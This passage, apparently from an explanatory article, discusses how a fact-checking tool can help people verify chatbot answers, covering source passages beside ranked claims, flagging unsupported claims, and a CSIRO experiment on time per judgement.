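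The tool could then show source passages beside the highest-ranked claims. It should search with a version of each sentence that makes sense on its own, since a phrase like "these parts" is no use in a search query. If a claim combines several facts, the tool should show a passage for each one and link to the full source. It should also flag any part of a claim for which it found no support, so that readers don't mistake a missing passage for proof of an error.

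It would be safer to leave out a one-sided AI explanation, or at least to show it only after the reader has given a verdict. The full answer should stay available, because most of the errors may be outside the key sentences. Readers also need a way to add their own claims to the list, since they may know of a risk that neither ranking reflects.

If a developer can provide only one aid and a reliable source is available, passages from that source are the best-supported choice. In the CSIRO experiment, they cut the time per judgement by 28 percent, with no sign that people caught fewer errors. But that experiment started with short answers and a known source document. When a chatbot's answer is long and cites nothing, the tool first has to pick out the claims and find sources to check them against. Key sentences can help pick out the claims.
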